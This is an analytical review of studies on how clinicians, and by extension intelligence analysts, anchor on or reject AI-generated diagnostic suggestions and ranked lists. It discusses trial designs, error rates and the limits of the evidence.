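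By this estimate, inexperienced radiologists copied 60% of suggestions and would have been right 49% of the time alone. Moderately experienced radiologists copied 57% and would have been right 57% of the time, while very experienced ones copied 37% and would have been right 72% of the time. If the estimate is right, experience both reduces copying and improves accuracy without the tool. The estimate is rough, because real readers probably accept correct suggestions more readily than wrong ones, and because the very experienced group had only five members.

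In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the same nine readers judged the same brain scans with and without an AI, which makes the AI's effect easier to isolate. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without the AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. All three groups had nearly the same results without the AI, so the experienced readers in this study do seem to have been less easily swayed.

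Having any medical training may matter more than how senior a clinician is. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment on skin disease with nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. Persuasive explanations led the public to trust the AI whether or not it was right. People with clinical training showed the same effect, but much more weakly.

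### When experts reject good advice

The same independence can lead experts to ignore correct suggestions. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists looking for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. The AI highlighted suspicious areas but gave no list. The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of readings, one without the AI and one with it, and give adoption and resistance rates for the four experts and the 18 other endoscopists.

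| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the AI | 71% | 68% |
| Adoption rate | 28% (16 of 57) | 38% (70 of 183) |
| Resistance rate | 72% (13 of 18) | 71% (37 of 52) |
| Correct with the AI | 74% | 75% |

The AI was right in 85% of cases for both experts and non-experts, so both groups would have done better by always following it. Experts would have gained slightly less, about 14 percentage points compared with 17. They also seem to have adopted the AI's correct advice less often, although with only four experts this could be chance. They were no better at resisting wrong advice. Experts reported more confidence than non-experts, whether or not they were right.

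Roser and colleagues instead emphasise that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a correct answer to a wrong one when the AI was also right (P = .042), which they attribute to a reluctance to trust algorithms. Experts did this in 2.7% of the cases where their first answer and the AI's were both right, and non-experts in 1.3%. But it happened only 11 times, five with experts and six with non-experts. The AI agreed with the endoscopist's first answer in all 11 cases, so ordinary second thoughts could explain the changes.

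Endoscopists much more often stuck to a wrong answer, doing so 154 times when the AI was right. Together with the 11 changes, these make up the 16% of cases in which they ended up wrong despite correct advice. Always following the AI would have produced a net gain of about 11 percentage points in correct answers. Roser and colleagues suggest a gain of about 16%, but this overlooks the 55 cases in which endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong.

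There is less evidence from ranked lists on how experience affects whether clinicians follow suggestions. Students had a larger net improvement than more experienced clinicians when using Iliad and QMR, but this doesn't show which group followed wrong suggestions more. Students also had more to learn from correct suggestions.

### Time pressure

A clinician in a hurry has less time to check a suggestion and may never reach the lower entries of a list. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on a task without a list. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

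An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common type of DNA test. Participants abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one 38 times in 560 (7%) and corrected a wrong estimate with the AI's help 29 times. Time pressure made no difference to how often they abandoned a correct estimate, which happened 19 times in 280 with the countdown and 19 times without it.

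The lost estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. But each average comes from only 19 estimates, and individual errors varied so much that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

The stronger evidence is a reliance score, which measures how far a pathologist's second estimate moved from the first towards the AI's. If the pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the pathologist then changes to 30%, the score is 0.5. The score averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (P = .017). It also fell with experience, by 0.06 for each step on a four-step scale from under 5 years to over 15.

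Relying more on the AI under time pressure could be sensible, because hurrying made the pathologists' own estimates less accurate but not the AI's. Without the AI, participants' average error rose from 13.6 points to 15.3 under the countdown. With the AI's help, it rose only from 11.7 to 12.2, so the AI made up for most of the harm from hurrying.

The higher score may not even show that participants paid more attention to the AI. People rarely give the same estimate twice, and nobody in the experiment made both estimates without help. If a pathologist's first estimate was too low and the AI's is about right, a second look at the image will often produce an estimate closer to the AI's, even if the pathologist ignores the AI, because both are close to the truth. That change would be scored as reliance. Hurried estimates vary more, so the score could rise under time pressure even among people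 who ignored the AI. The researchers' regression analysis, in which the AI's estimate had more weight under time pressure, has the same weakness. A group that made both estimates unaided would show how large this effect is.

The closest evidence on lists comes from Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint experiment, in which the matching print's position influenced examiners more when they spent little time on a comparison. But the examiners chose how long to spend, and they may have spent less time on some comparisons because those were easy or looked unpromising. Harada and colleagues gave every physician two minutes per case, so their trial can't show whether more time would have helped.

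### Past accuracy

*Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, by van den Berge and colleagues, found that residents did not follow suggestions more readily after several correct ones in a row. The 38 residents read eight written cases, each with one suggested diagnosis, and had 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree. Half saw four correct suggestions and then four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first.

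Residents who had just seen the correct suggestions accepted an average of 1.47 of the four wrong ones (37%), compared with 1.84 (46%) for those who started with the wrong ones. The difference is in the opposite direction from the one the researchers predicted, but it is small enough to be chance. (The article's text says that residents accepted 52% of wrong suggestions overall, but its averages imply 41%.)

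Dratsch and colleagues began their mammography experiment with a training set of ten mammograms, all with correct suggestions. Accuracy then fell steeply whenever a suggestion was wrong. The training set may have made the radiologists too trusting, but all of them went through it, so the experiment can't show whether the wrong suggestions would have misled just as many without it.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Four correct suggestions may be too few to build trust, especially when they aren't attributed to a source. Van den Berge's residents also had to judge whether each suggestion was right, and they accepted only about 80% of the correct ones, so many of them would not have thought the first four were all correct. Ten correct answers from a named AI system might have a stronger effect.

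A good record is evidence that a tool is accurate, so a clinician should trust a tool more after it has been right ten times out of ten, even though this means accepting some more of its later mistakes. To find out whether clinicians overreact to a good record, researchers would have to vary the record between groups and compare the change in acceptance with the change that the record justifies. With a ranked list, they would also need to separate how often the tool includes the correct diagnosis from how often it puts that diagnosis first, since a tool can nearly always include it and still seldom rank it at the top.

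### Prompting doubt

If clinicians follow wrong lists because they don't stop to question them, a reminder to do so should help. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested this in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. Twenty physicians at a Japanese university hospital read 20 patient histories, each with a ranked list of ten diagnoses from an automated history-taking system. For each case, they had three minutes to write down up to three diagnoses of their own. The list contained the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten randomly chosen physicians also had to say for each case whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

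The question did not help. Physicians who had to answer it found the correct diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others (P = .27). With ten physicians in each group, the true effect could range from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13.

Their answers to the question suggest why.

| | Physician said it was on the list | Physician said it was not |
|---|---|---|
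| Correct diagnosis on the list | 87 | 13 |
| Correct diagnosis not on the list | 64 | 36 |

Physicians were prompted to doubt the lists, but they approved 151 of 200 when only 100 were good. They could tell good lists from bad to some extent, approving the good ones 23 percentage points more often, but they still approved nearly two thirds of the bad ones.

One reason may be that a physician who doesn't know what is wrong with the patient can't easily tell whether a list of ten diseases includes the right one. The natural shortcut is to check whether one's own diagnosis is on the list, and it often will be, even when that diagnosis is wrong and the list omits the correct one. Such matches were common in Harada and colleagues' earlier trial, even among physicians who never saw the list.

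Sakamoto and colleagues found that physicians who judged the list correctly also diagnosed the patient correctly more often than those who misjudged it (54.5% of cases compared with 20.8%). They take this as a sign that better judgement of the list could improve diagnosis. But knowing the diagnosis could just as well make the list easier to judge, since a physician who has recognised appendicitis only has to check whether it is on the list.

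The question may also have increased physicians' trust in the tool. Afterwards, those who had answered it estimated the list's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group. The true figure for these cases was 50%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (P = .12), but if it is real, asking physicians to look for the correct diagnosis on the list may have encouraged them to assume it was there.

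Attempts to change clinicians' general attitude to AI have not done better. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a pilot study of mammography with single suggestions. Researchers tried to influence how radiologists felt about the AI beforehand, but errors did not differ significantly across the four groups. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, trained physicians still scored lower when given erroneous advice, but the trial did not compare them with untrained physicians.

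A more specific question might work better. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest asking where the list is inconsistent with the patient's findings, which a physician can answer without already knowing the diagnosis. For instance, if pneumonia tops the list but the patient has a swollen leg and a clear chest X-ray, the physician has a reason to doubt pneumonia before thinking of embolism. But clinicians can also find inconsistencies in correct diagnoses, because patients seldom match the textbook. In a study by Lambe and colleagues, students wrote down the evidence for and against each of their diagnoses and changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

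## Results with real patients

Most experiments on diagnostic lists use written or simulated cases, and clinicians may treat a list differently when the patient is real. Researchers also tend to pick hard cases, because a tool can't improve on a diagnosis that clinicians already get right. In the Iliad and QMR trial, participants listed the correct diagnosis unaided in 39.5% of attempts. Real patients are often easier to diagnose. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Accuracy and Effects of Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors' admission diagnoses at a Beijing hospital matched the discharge diagnoses about 70% of the time before the hospital had a diagnostic tool. A list that helps with hard vignettes could therefore do net harm on a ward, where doctors have more correct diagnoses that it could lead them to abandon.

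Experimenters also often set the tool's error rate. Dratsch and colleagues, for example, made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. Clinicians may become wary of a tool that makes that many mistakes but may stop checking one that is wrong once a week.

A vignette usually ends with the participant's answer, whereas a real doctor can order tests and see the patient again. For example, a doctor might accept the top suggestion of pneumonia when the patient has a pulmonary embolism. A clear chest X-ray may then make the doctor reconsider, or the doctor may prescribe antibiotics and never order the scan that would show the clot. A vignette study would record the same wrong answer in both cases. Participants may also take less care than they would at work, because their answers have no consequences for a patient.

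In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) point out that doctors working from a vignette can only make reasoning errors, because they are given all the information. In a clinic, doctors also face interruptions, look after several patients at once and miss findings, and a list of diseases can't replace an examination they didn't do.

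Busy clinicians may not open the tool. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (2022) cites a study in which clinicians used Isabel for an average of 3 out of 4,840 patients over three months. Consulting it usually took an extra 4 to 7 minutes.

### Diagnostic errors in a Japanese clinic

The same article describes a tool at Nagano Chuo Hospital that clinicians don't have to open. Patients answered about 20 questions on a tablet in the waiting room, and the physician received a written history with a ranked list of ten diseases. The researchers studied 146 patients who used the system between July 2019 and June 2020 and then had an unplanned hospital admission within 14 days. Reviewers found a diagnostic error at the first visit in 16 cases (11.0%).

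The final diagnosis was known for 138 patients, and the list contained it for exactly half of them. Physicians made 5 errors among the 69 patients whose list contained the final diagnosis (7%) and 11 among the 69 whose list did not (16%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = .18). (One sentence in the article's discussion has the two groups the wrong way round.)

Even a clear difference would not show that the list helped, because some patients are hard for both the physician and the tool. In an invented example, physicians diagnose 200 patients, half straightforward and half difficult, without reading the tool's lists. They misdiagnose 4% of the straightforward patients and 20% of the difficult ones. The tool lists the correct disease for 75 of the straightforward patients and 25 of the difficult ones. The physicians then make 8 errors among the 100 patients whose list is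 right and 16 among the other 100, which is close to the Japanese result.

Age may have created a link of this kind. Fifteen of the 16 errors involved patients aged 65 or over, and the researchers note that automated history-taking has been difficult with older people.

The individual errors are more informative about anchoring. The table covers the eight errors in which the list contained the physician's first diagnosis, the final diagnosis or both.

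| Physician's first diagnosis | Rank on the list | Final diagnosis | Rank on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious enteritis | 3 | Diverticular bleeding | 1 |
| Acid reflux | 4 | Gallbladder inflammation | Absent |
| Constipation | 4 | Intestinal obstruction | Absent |
| Heart failure | 10 | Pulmonary embolism | Absent |
| Upper respiratory infection | Absent | Kidney infection | 3 |
| Unknown | – | Heart failure | 8 |
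| Enteritis | Absent | Intestinal obstruction | 9 |
| Upper respiratory infection | Absent | Interstitial pneumonia | 10 |

The physician's wrong diagnosis did not match the tool's first suggestion in any of the 16 errors, so physicians simply adopting that suggestion explains none of them. In the one case where the tool ranked the correct disease first, the physician chose the third entry. Three of the five correct entries that physicians did not use were ranked eighth or lower. This would fit physicians overlooking the bottom of the list, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern.

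Most of the errors had causes that no list could fix. Reviewers found problems with the ordering of tests in 13 of the 16 cases and with the physical examination in 9. The study covers only patients who ended up in hospital, so it excludes anyone who went home with the tool's wrong top suggestion as a diagnosis and recovered anyway. The researchers did not record whether physicians had read the lists or what they thought beforehand.

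### A randomised trial in emergency departments

Random assignment removes the confounding by case difficulty. Hautz and colleagues' DDX-BRO trial randomly assigned four Swiss emergency departments to one of two sequences of alternating periods with and without Isabel. The 1,204 patients were adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. In the Isabel periods, a resident physician took the history, examined the patient, entered the findings and read the suggestions before ordering further tests. Residents discussed every case with a senior colleague in all periods.

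The main outcome was a sign of possible diagnostic trouble within 14 days: death, unscheduled medical care, a changed diagnosis, or an unexpected move to intensive care within a day of admission. It occurred in 100 of 559 patients with Isabel (18%) and 119 of 645 without it (18%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30).

Low use doesn't explain the result. Study nurses reminded residents to consult Isabel, and residents failed to do so for only 40 of the 559 patients (7%). Some may have opened it as a formality, although questionnaires and usage data suggested that they almost always used it as intended. Even so, the differentials they recorded were no longer with Isabel than without it, and they gave no alternative to the main diagnosis for 79% of patients with Isabel and 78% without. Isabel did lengthen clinicians' lists in vignette studies. The Swiss figures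 may differ because they describe diagnoses at discharge, when tests had probably ruled out many alternatives.

Hautz and colleagues wanted residents to use Isabel early. The trial by Sibbald and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that early use works better, did not find it better than late use. The early group in that trial consulted Isabel knowing little more than the main complaint. The Swiss residents had already taken a history and examined the patient, so they were closer to the trial's late group.

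The trial's group totals can't show how often anchoring occurred, because gained and dropped diagnoses cancel out, but they do put a rough limit on net harm. The diagnosis changed after the visit for 41 of 556 patients with Isabel (7%) and 60 of 640 without (9%), an adjusted odds ratio of 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13). At the top of that interval, Isabel would have raised the rate from 9.4% to about 10.5%, so a large net increase in changed diagnoses is unlikely.

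Counting changed diagnoses misses some wrong ones, though. Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* that the raters assumed no change for patients without documented follow-up care. A quarter of the patients (303) went home and had no documented follow-up care. If Isabel misled a resident about one of these patients, the wrong diagnosis would count as unchanged. The two raters also agreed only moderately on a test set of 100 cases (a kappa of 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and inconsistent ratings make a real difference between groups harder to detect.

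DDX-BRO logged everything that residents entered and every list they received. Hautz and colleagues planned to report separately how often the lists contained the diagnosis recorded 14 days later. They could also use the logs to count how often a resident's wrong diagnosis matched one of Isabel's suggestions. They could not tell how many of those matches were coincidental, because residents did not record a diagnosis before seeing the list and Isabel produced no lists for the comparison patients.

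### When the list shapes the recorded diagnosis

Field studies usually judge a tool against the diagnosis in the patient's record, but the doctor who recorded it may have already seen the tool's list. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested a tool, built into the electronic records of Peking University Third Hospital, that ranks ten possible diagnoses. They measured its accuracy only on 27,250 admissions from before doctors could see the list. The discharge diagnosis was first in 75.5% of cases, among the first three in 87.5% and missing from the list in 6.4%. These figures may overstate the tool's accuracy because it was trained on nearly ten years of the same hospital's cases, and Tao and colleagues do not describe keeping the test admissions out of the training data.

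Suppose a patient has an embolism, but the tool lists pneumonia first. The admitting doctor writes down pneumonia, the ward treats the patient for it, and the patient improves enough to go home with pneumonia as the discharge diagnosis. Anyone who later checks the record will conclude that the tool and the doctor were both right.

This possibility makes the before-and-after results harder to interpret. The hospital introduced the tool in November 2018, and agreement between admission and discharge diagnoses rose from 70.4% to 72.6% over the next 6,863 admissions. Tao and colleagues attribute the rise to better admission diagnoses, but agreement would also rise if doctors corrected fewer wrong ones. The tool's first suggestion had differed from the discharge diagnosis in about 25 of every 100 earlier admissions. It would account for the whole rise if, in two or three of every 25 such cases,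 doctors now kept the wrong suggestion until discharge when they would previously have revised their diagnosis.

The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedics and general surgery rising from 39% of admissions before the tool was introduced to 68% afterwards, but the main regression adjusted only for age and sex. A separate analysis of weekly trends estimated an immediate rise in agreement of 6.7 percentage points (2.4 to 11.0), but this was not significant when the analysis began in January 2018 (P = .22). The median hospital stay fell from seven days to six, which the different mix of departments might also explain.

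A newer study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), has a similar difficulty. It tested a version of Google's AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment and suggested possible diagnoses to them. The clinic's physicians and nurse practitioners received a summary and the transcript, which included those suggestions.

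Ninety-eight patients kept their appointments. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output determined the final diagnoses from the patients' records. With very close matches counted, the final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion for 55 patients (56%), among its first three for 73 (about 75%), and among its first seven for 88 (90%).

The internists were independent of AMIE, but the records they read came partly from clinicians who had received its suggestions. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and AMIE tended to be more accurate for these patients than for the rest. This would be expected if clinicians had taken some of their diagnoses from AMIE, but illnesses that need no test may simply be easier to identify. The clinicians' exposure to AMIE's suggestions also weakens the finding that their lists and AMIE's were of similar quality.

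For 33 patients, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, but not in first place. Anchoring on the first suggestion would do the most avoidable damage in these cases, but Brodeur and colleagues can't show whether it happened, because they had no group without AMIE and did not collect clinicians' opinions before they read the list. In 16 of 60 survey responses, clinicians reported that they had no chance to review the transcript or summary beforehand, although they could still have heard AMIE's suggestions from the patient. In 57% of the other 44 responses, clinicians thought AMIE had probably or definitely changed what they did. The physicians who supervised the chats warned in interviews about the risk of diagnostic anchoring, but they had not measured it.

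### Recording the clinician's opinion first

An older study did record what doctors thought before they saw a list of suggestions. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006) let junior doctors at four English children's units consult Isabel whenever they were unsure about a patient. The doctors typed in their diagnoses and plans, saw ten suggestions from Isabel and then revised their entries. For each case, senior paediatricians specified which diagnoses a safe assessment had to include.

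Across 104 patients, the number of assessments that fell short of this standard dropped from 47 to 34. Doctors added the correct discharge diagnosis in three cases and deleted no diagnosis that the panel considered important. In five other cases, they ignored a suggestion that would have filled a gap. Rethinking alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because every important diagnosis that doctors added was among Isabel's suggestions. But this version of Isabel grouped diseases by body system, so the study can't show how doctors would respond to a top suggestion. Several of the researchers also had ties to Isabel.

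The study suggests why such records are rare. Doctors tried to open Isabel 595 times but completed both steps only 125 times, partly because of slow connections and a shortage of computers. Many also found it cumbersome to enter their own decisions first. The doctors who completed both steps may have been less busy or more careful than their colleagues.

AI Consult, a tool in Kenyan primary care clinics, avoids this burden by reading what the clinician has already typed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model checks the notes each time the clinician leaves a field such as the diagnosis. The tool then shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing. Clinicians used an earlier version, which worked only on request, in about 60% of visits and often did not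 act on correct advice.

In a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the newer version of AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. Independent physicians identified the errors from the written notes, so part of the improvement could reflect fuller notes, which the tool also encourages. The researchers came from the clinics' operator and from OpenAI, which made the underlying model. AI Consult comments on the clinician's own entry and does not rank alternatives. A clinician could still abandon a correct diagnosis because of an alert, but comparing error rates between groups doesn't show how often that happened.

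A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients cared for by 103 clinicians. The tool improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. ReachMD reported that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Because many primary care patients recover even after a wrong diagnosis, such a rare outcome could hide many changes in diagnosis, good and bad.

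### What nobody has measured in practice

To measure anchoring on a ranked list, a study with real patients needs to record the clinician's opinion before the list appears, use a list with a clear order, and include similar patients whose clinicians don't see the list. None of these studies did all three.

| Study | Clinician's diagnosis recorded first | Ranked list | Comparison patients without the tool |
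|---|---|---|---|
| *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* | No | Yes | No |
| Hautz and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tao and colleagues | No | Yes | Earlier patients only |
| Brodeur and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Ramnarayan and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Korom and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

These studies therefore don't show how often a ranked list leads clinicians treating real patients to adopt a wrong first suggestion or drop a correct diagnosis, or how often they pass over a correct entry lower down. In 2016, Riches and colleagues called for research on the ranking of diagnoses, but none of the later field studies in the table varied the ranking.

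In a suitable trial, the tool could produce a list for every patient after the clinician has entered a working diagnosis, then display it for a random half. Reviewers who had seen neither the list nor the clinician's diagnosis would decide what the patient had, relying on test results where possible. In the simulated consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues studied, physicians matched a wrong leading suggestion 57% of the time when they could see it and 40% when they could not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, a trial would need about 140 patients with a wrong first suggestion in each group. If the tool were as accurate as AMIE was in Boston, the trial would need roughly 640 patients in total, or somewhat more to allow for clinicians who each treat several of them. By comparison, DDX-BRO enrolled nearly twice as many.

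## How far the findings apply to intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts also work from lists. A program might rank possible explanations for an event or queue messages and people for closer review. Nearly all the evidence on how readers respond to such lists comes from medicine, so its value to analysts depends on how similar their work is to clinicians' work.

In *Intelligence Analysis Turning a Craft Into a Profession*, Marrin repeats a claim from a 2005 article with Clemente that intelligence analysis is very similar to medical diagnosis. Both combine skill learned on the job with specialised academic knowledge. A doctor infers a disease from symptoms and test results, and an analyst infers a government's intentions from satellite images and intercepted messages. Both have incomplete information and must choose between explanations that all fit much of it.

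In a hypothetical case where this comparison holds, a neighbouring country moves an armoured brigade to a railway station near the border, and a program ranks five explanations for the move.

| Rank | Explanation | Program's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annual exercise | 50% |
| 2 | Routine rotation of troops | 20% |
| 3 | Show of force before negotiations | 15% |
| 4 | Feint to draw defenders away from another sector | 10% |
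| 5 | Preparation for an attack | 5% |

Suppose the neighbour is in fact preparing an attack. The correct explanation is on the list, but in last place.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Doctors have a fairly stable catalogue of diseases, and researchers can test a diagnostic tool on hundreds of past cases. Brigades rarely move to this border, so there are few cases to test the program on. If it had ranked explanations for 12 earlier movements and put the right one first for nine of them, its top-1 accuracy would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95%. The analyst couldn't tell whether the first entry is wrong more than half the time or nearly always right. The movement might also have an unprecedented cause, which a program that learned from past movements would probably not list.

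The explanations can also overlap or change. The neighbour could hold a real exercise as a show of force, or begin an exercise and then decide to attack. A patient can have two diseases at once, but neither disease depends on a decision that someone has yet to make.

Deception is a bigger problem. One disease can resemble another, but an adversary who knows what the program looks for can deliberately put a harmless explanation at the top of its list. Suppose that a pattern of radio traffic accompanies 80% of real exercises and only 20% of preparations for an attack. Detecting it multiplies the odds of an exercise over an attack by four, from 2.5:1 to the 10:1 on the program's list. If the neighbour now fakes the traffic before 80% of its attacks, the traffic is no evidence either way, and the odds should have stayed at 2.5:1.

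Analysts may also never learn whether they were right. If the brigade goes home after three weeks, it may have finished an exercise, or the neighbour may have called off an attack because the defenders were on alert. Clinicians have this problem too, though to a lesser degree, because tests don't confirm every diagnosis. Without knowing which views were right, analysts can't learn how far to trust the program, and researchers can't count the correct views that analysts dropped.

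### Adopting the leading explanation

People are most likely to adopt a wrong top suggestion when it is hard to check, as it often is for intelligence analysts. Analysts also usually have too few past cases to tell whether the program is accurate enough to justify deferring to it.

*Strategies for Analytical Judgment* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999) warns that analysts too often "satisfice", choosing the first hypothesis that seems good enough instead of carefully identifying all the possibilities. An analyst who does this with the list above will stop at the first entry, the exercise. If the program had listed the show of force first, the analyst might have stopped there instead. The order would determine the answer even if the analyst didn't overrate the first entry, because the analyst never compared it with the others.

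Following a program could still be an improvement, because analysts' unaided rankings can be poor. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 British analysts a problem with a calculable answer. They had to judge which of a region's four tribes a captive belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and which of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, the captive had. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe.

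The table shows the probabilities that follow if the characteristics are independent within each tribe. The last column repeats the calculation as if the tribes were equally common.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability for the captive | Probability if base rates are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

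The best answer is Conda, but someone who ignored the population shares would choose Acanda, the rarest tribe. Thirty-four of the 50 analysts did not use the shares. Of the 49 who reached a conclusion, 17 (35%) chose Conda, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Only three of the 41 whose full ranking was clear put all four tribes in the right order.

Half of the analysts had just learned the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which intelligence agencies teach to protect against bias. Users draw up a table of hypotheses and evidence, rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. ACH therefore produces its own ranked list, and it doesn't count evidence in favour of a hypothesis. It made no difference to accuracy. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 who didn't.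 Only three of the analysts who used ACH took the population shares into account, compared with 13 of the others.

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) examined the probabilities the same analysts gave. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100% and then averaged them across all 50 analysts, the mean error fell by 61%. Much of this reduction came from smoothing out extreme answers, since averaging random numbers reduced the error to a similar degree. But averaging the analysts' figures also brought the tribes closer to the right order, which averaging random numbers did not. Several independent rankings can evidently be better than one, and a program could supply one of them.

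A program that did the calculation correctly would put Conda first, and these analysts would have been right to adopt its answer. But the exercise was unusually favourable to a program, because the researchers supplied every hypothesis and exact frequencies, and ruled out deception by telling the analysts that the captive had taken a truth serum. The analysts averaged only 14 months' experience, so more senior ones might have ranked the tribes better.

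### Giving up a correct view

An analyst must already hold a correct view to drop it, and will probably drop it only if the program seems better informed. Suppose the analyst in the border example already suspects an attack because the brigade has brought a field hospital. If the program ranks attack fifth, the analyst may decide that the hospital is part of the exercise.

Experiments suggest that analysts readily form an early view and hold on to it firmly. In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989), Army intelligence analysts judged which route an enemy would use to attack and how confident they were. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the procedure. The analysts worked in pairs, chose between three routes and then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported one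 of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral.

The balanced evidence gave them no reason to become more confident, but their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but gave it less weight than a supporting one. Often they treated it as neutral, and sometimes as deliberate deception. Treating contrary evidence as deception has no close equivalent in medicine. It is sometimes correct, but it also lets an analyst explain away almost anything. For example, an analyst who expects an exercise can dismiss the field hospital as a bluff.

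Cheikes and colleagues ran a similar test with 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants weighed three explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, using 60 pieces of evidence given in four rounds. The early rounds favoured two of the explanations, but the researchers rated the evidence as a whole as favouring the third, friction between the powder bags. At the end, participants on average still considered friction less likely than the leading explanation. The gap was 32% to 36% among those who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and 29% to 43% among the rest.

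Cheikes and colleagues consider this only weak evidence of anchoring, because participants did not always agree with the researchers about how strong each piece of evidence was. They found clearer signs of confirmation bias. The more likely participants thought an explanation was, the more weight they gave to later evidence for it. The correlation was 0.23 among those who had worked as analysts and 0.47 among the others. ACH reduced the bias only in participants without analyst experience.

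The analysts formed their views without a program, so these results can't show how often a program's list would change their minds. If analysts hold to their views against a program as firmly as they did against contrary reports, they will seldom change their minds, whether they are right or wrong. The family doctors in England and Greece who saw a list late behaved in much this way. An analyst who reads the list first might instead start by assuming an exercise and give too little weight to later reports that point to an attack.

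Some evidence suggests that findings from other fields apply to analysts. Whitesmith's *Predicting Serial Position Effects* pools experiments on whether evidence has more influence when it comes early or late, and finds no compelling evidence that the effect differs between intelligence tasks and others. The amount of information, reliance on memory and accountability for the result probably do influence the effect. But the lack of a clear difference between tasks doesn't prove that the effect is the same, and the experiments tested the order of evidence rather than the order of explanations on a list.

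### Lower entries and long queues

A clinician may overlook a correct diagnosis low on a list of 40, but an analyst will probably read all five explanations for the brigade's movement. The greater risk is that the analyst will dismiss an attack because it is ranked fifth. Suppose that being caught unprepared would do 100 times as much harm as putting the defenders on alert, and that an alert would prevent that harm. An alert is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1%, and the program's estimate is 5%. Doctors reason the same way when they test for an embolism they think is unlikely. However, a scan will usually show whether the patient has an embolism, whereas a neighbour planning an attack will try to hide the fuel and ammunition that would reveal it.

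Accepting one of several rival explanations usually means rejecting the rest. A queue of leads is different because each lead is a separate case. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) mentions Lavender, an Israeli system for searching databases of suspected combatants and recommending targets. Its recommendation about one suspect can be right or wrong regardless of its other recommendations.

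Suppose a program ranks 200 intercepted messages a day. Ten of them matter, and the analyst has time to open 50. If the program ranks seven of the ten in the top 50, the analyst will miss the other three however good their judgement is. Unlike a clinician who passes over a suggestion on the screen, the analyst has no time to open those three. Top-1 accuracy is therefore of little use here. A better measure is the share of important messages ranked high enough for the analyst to open.

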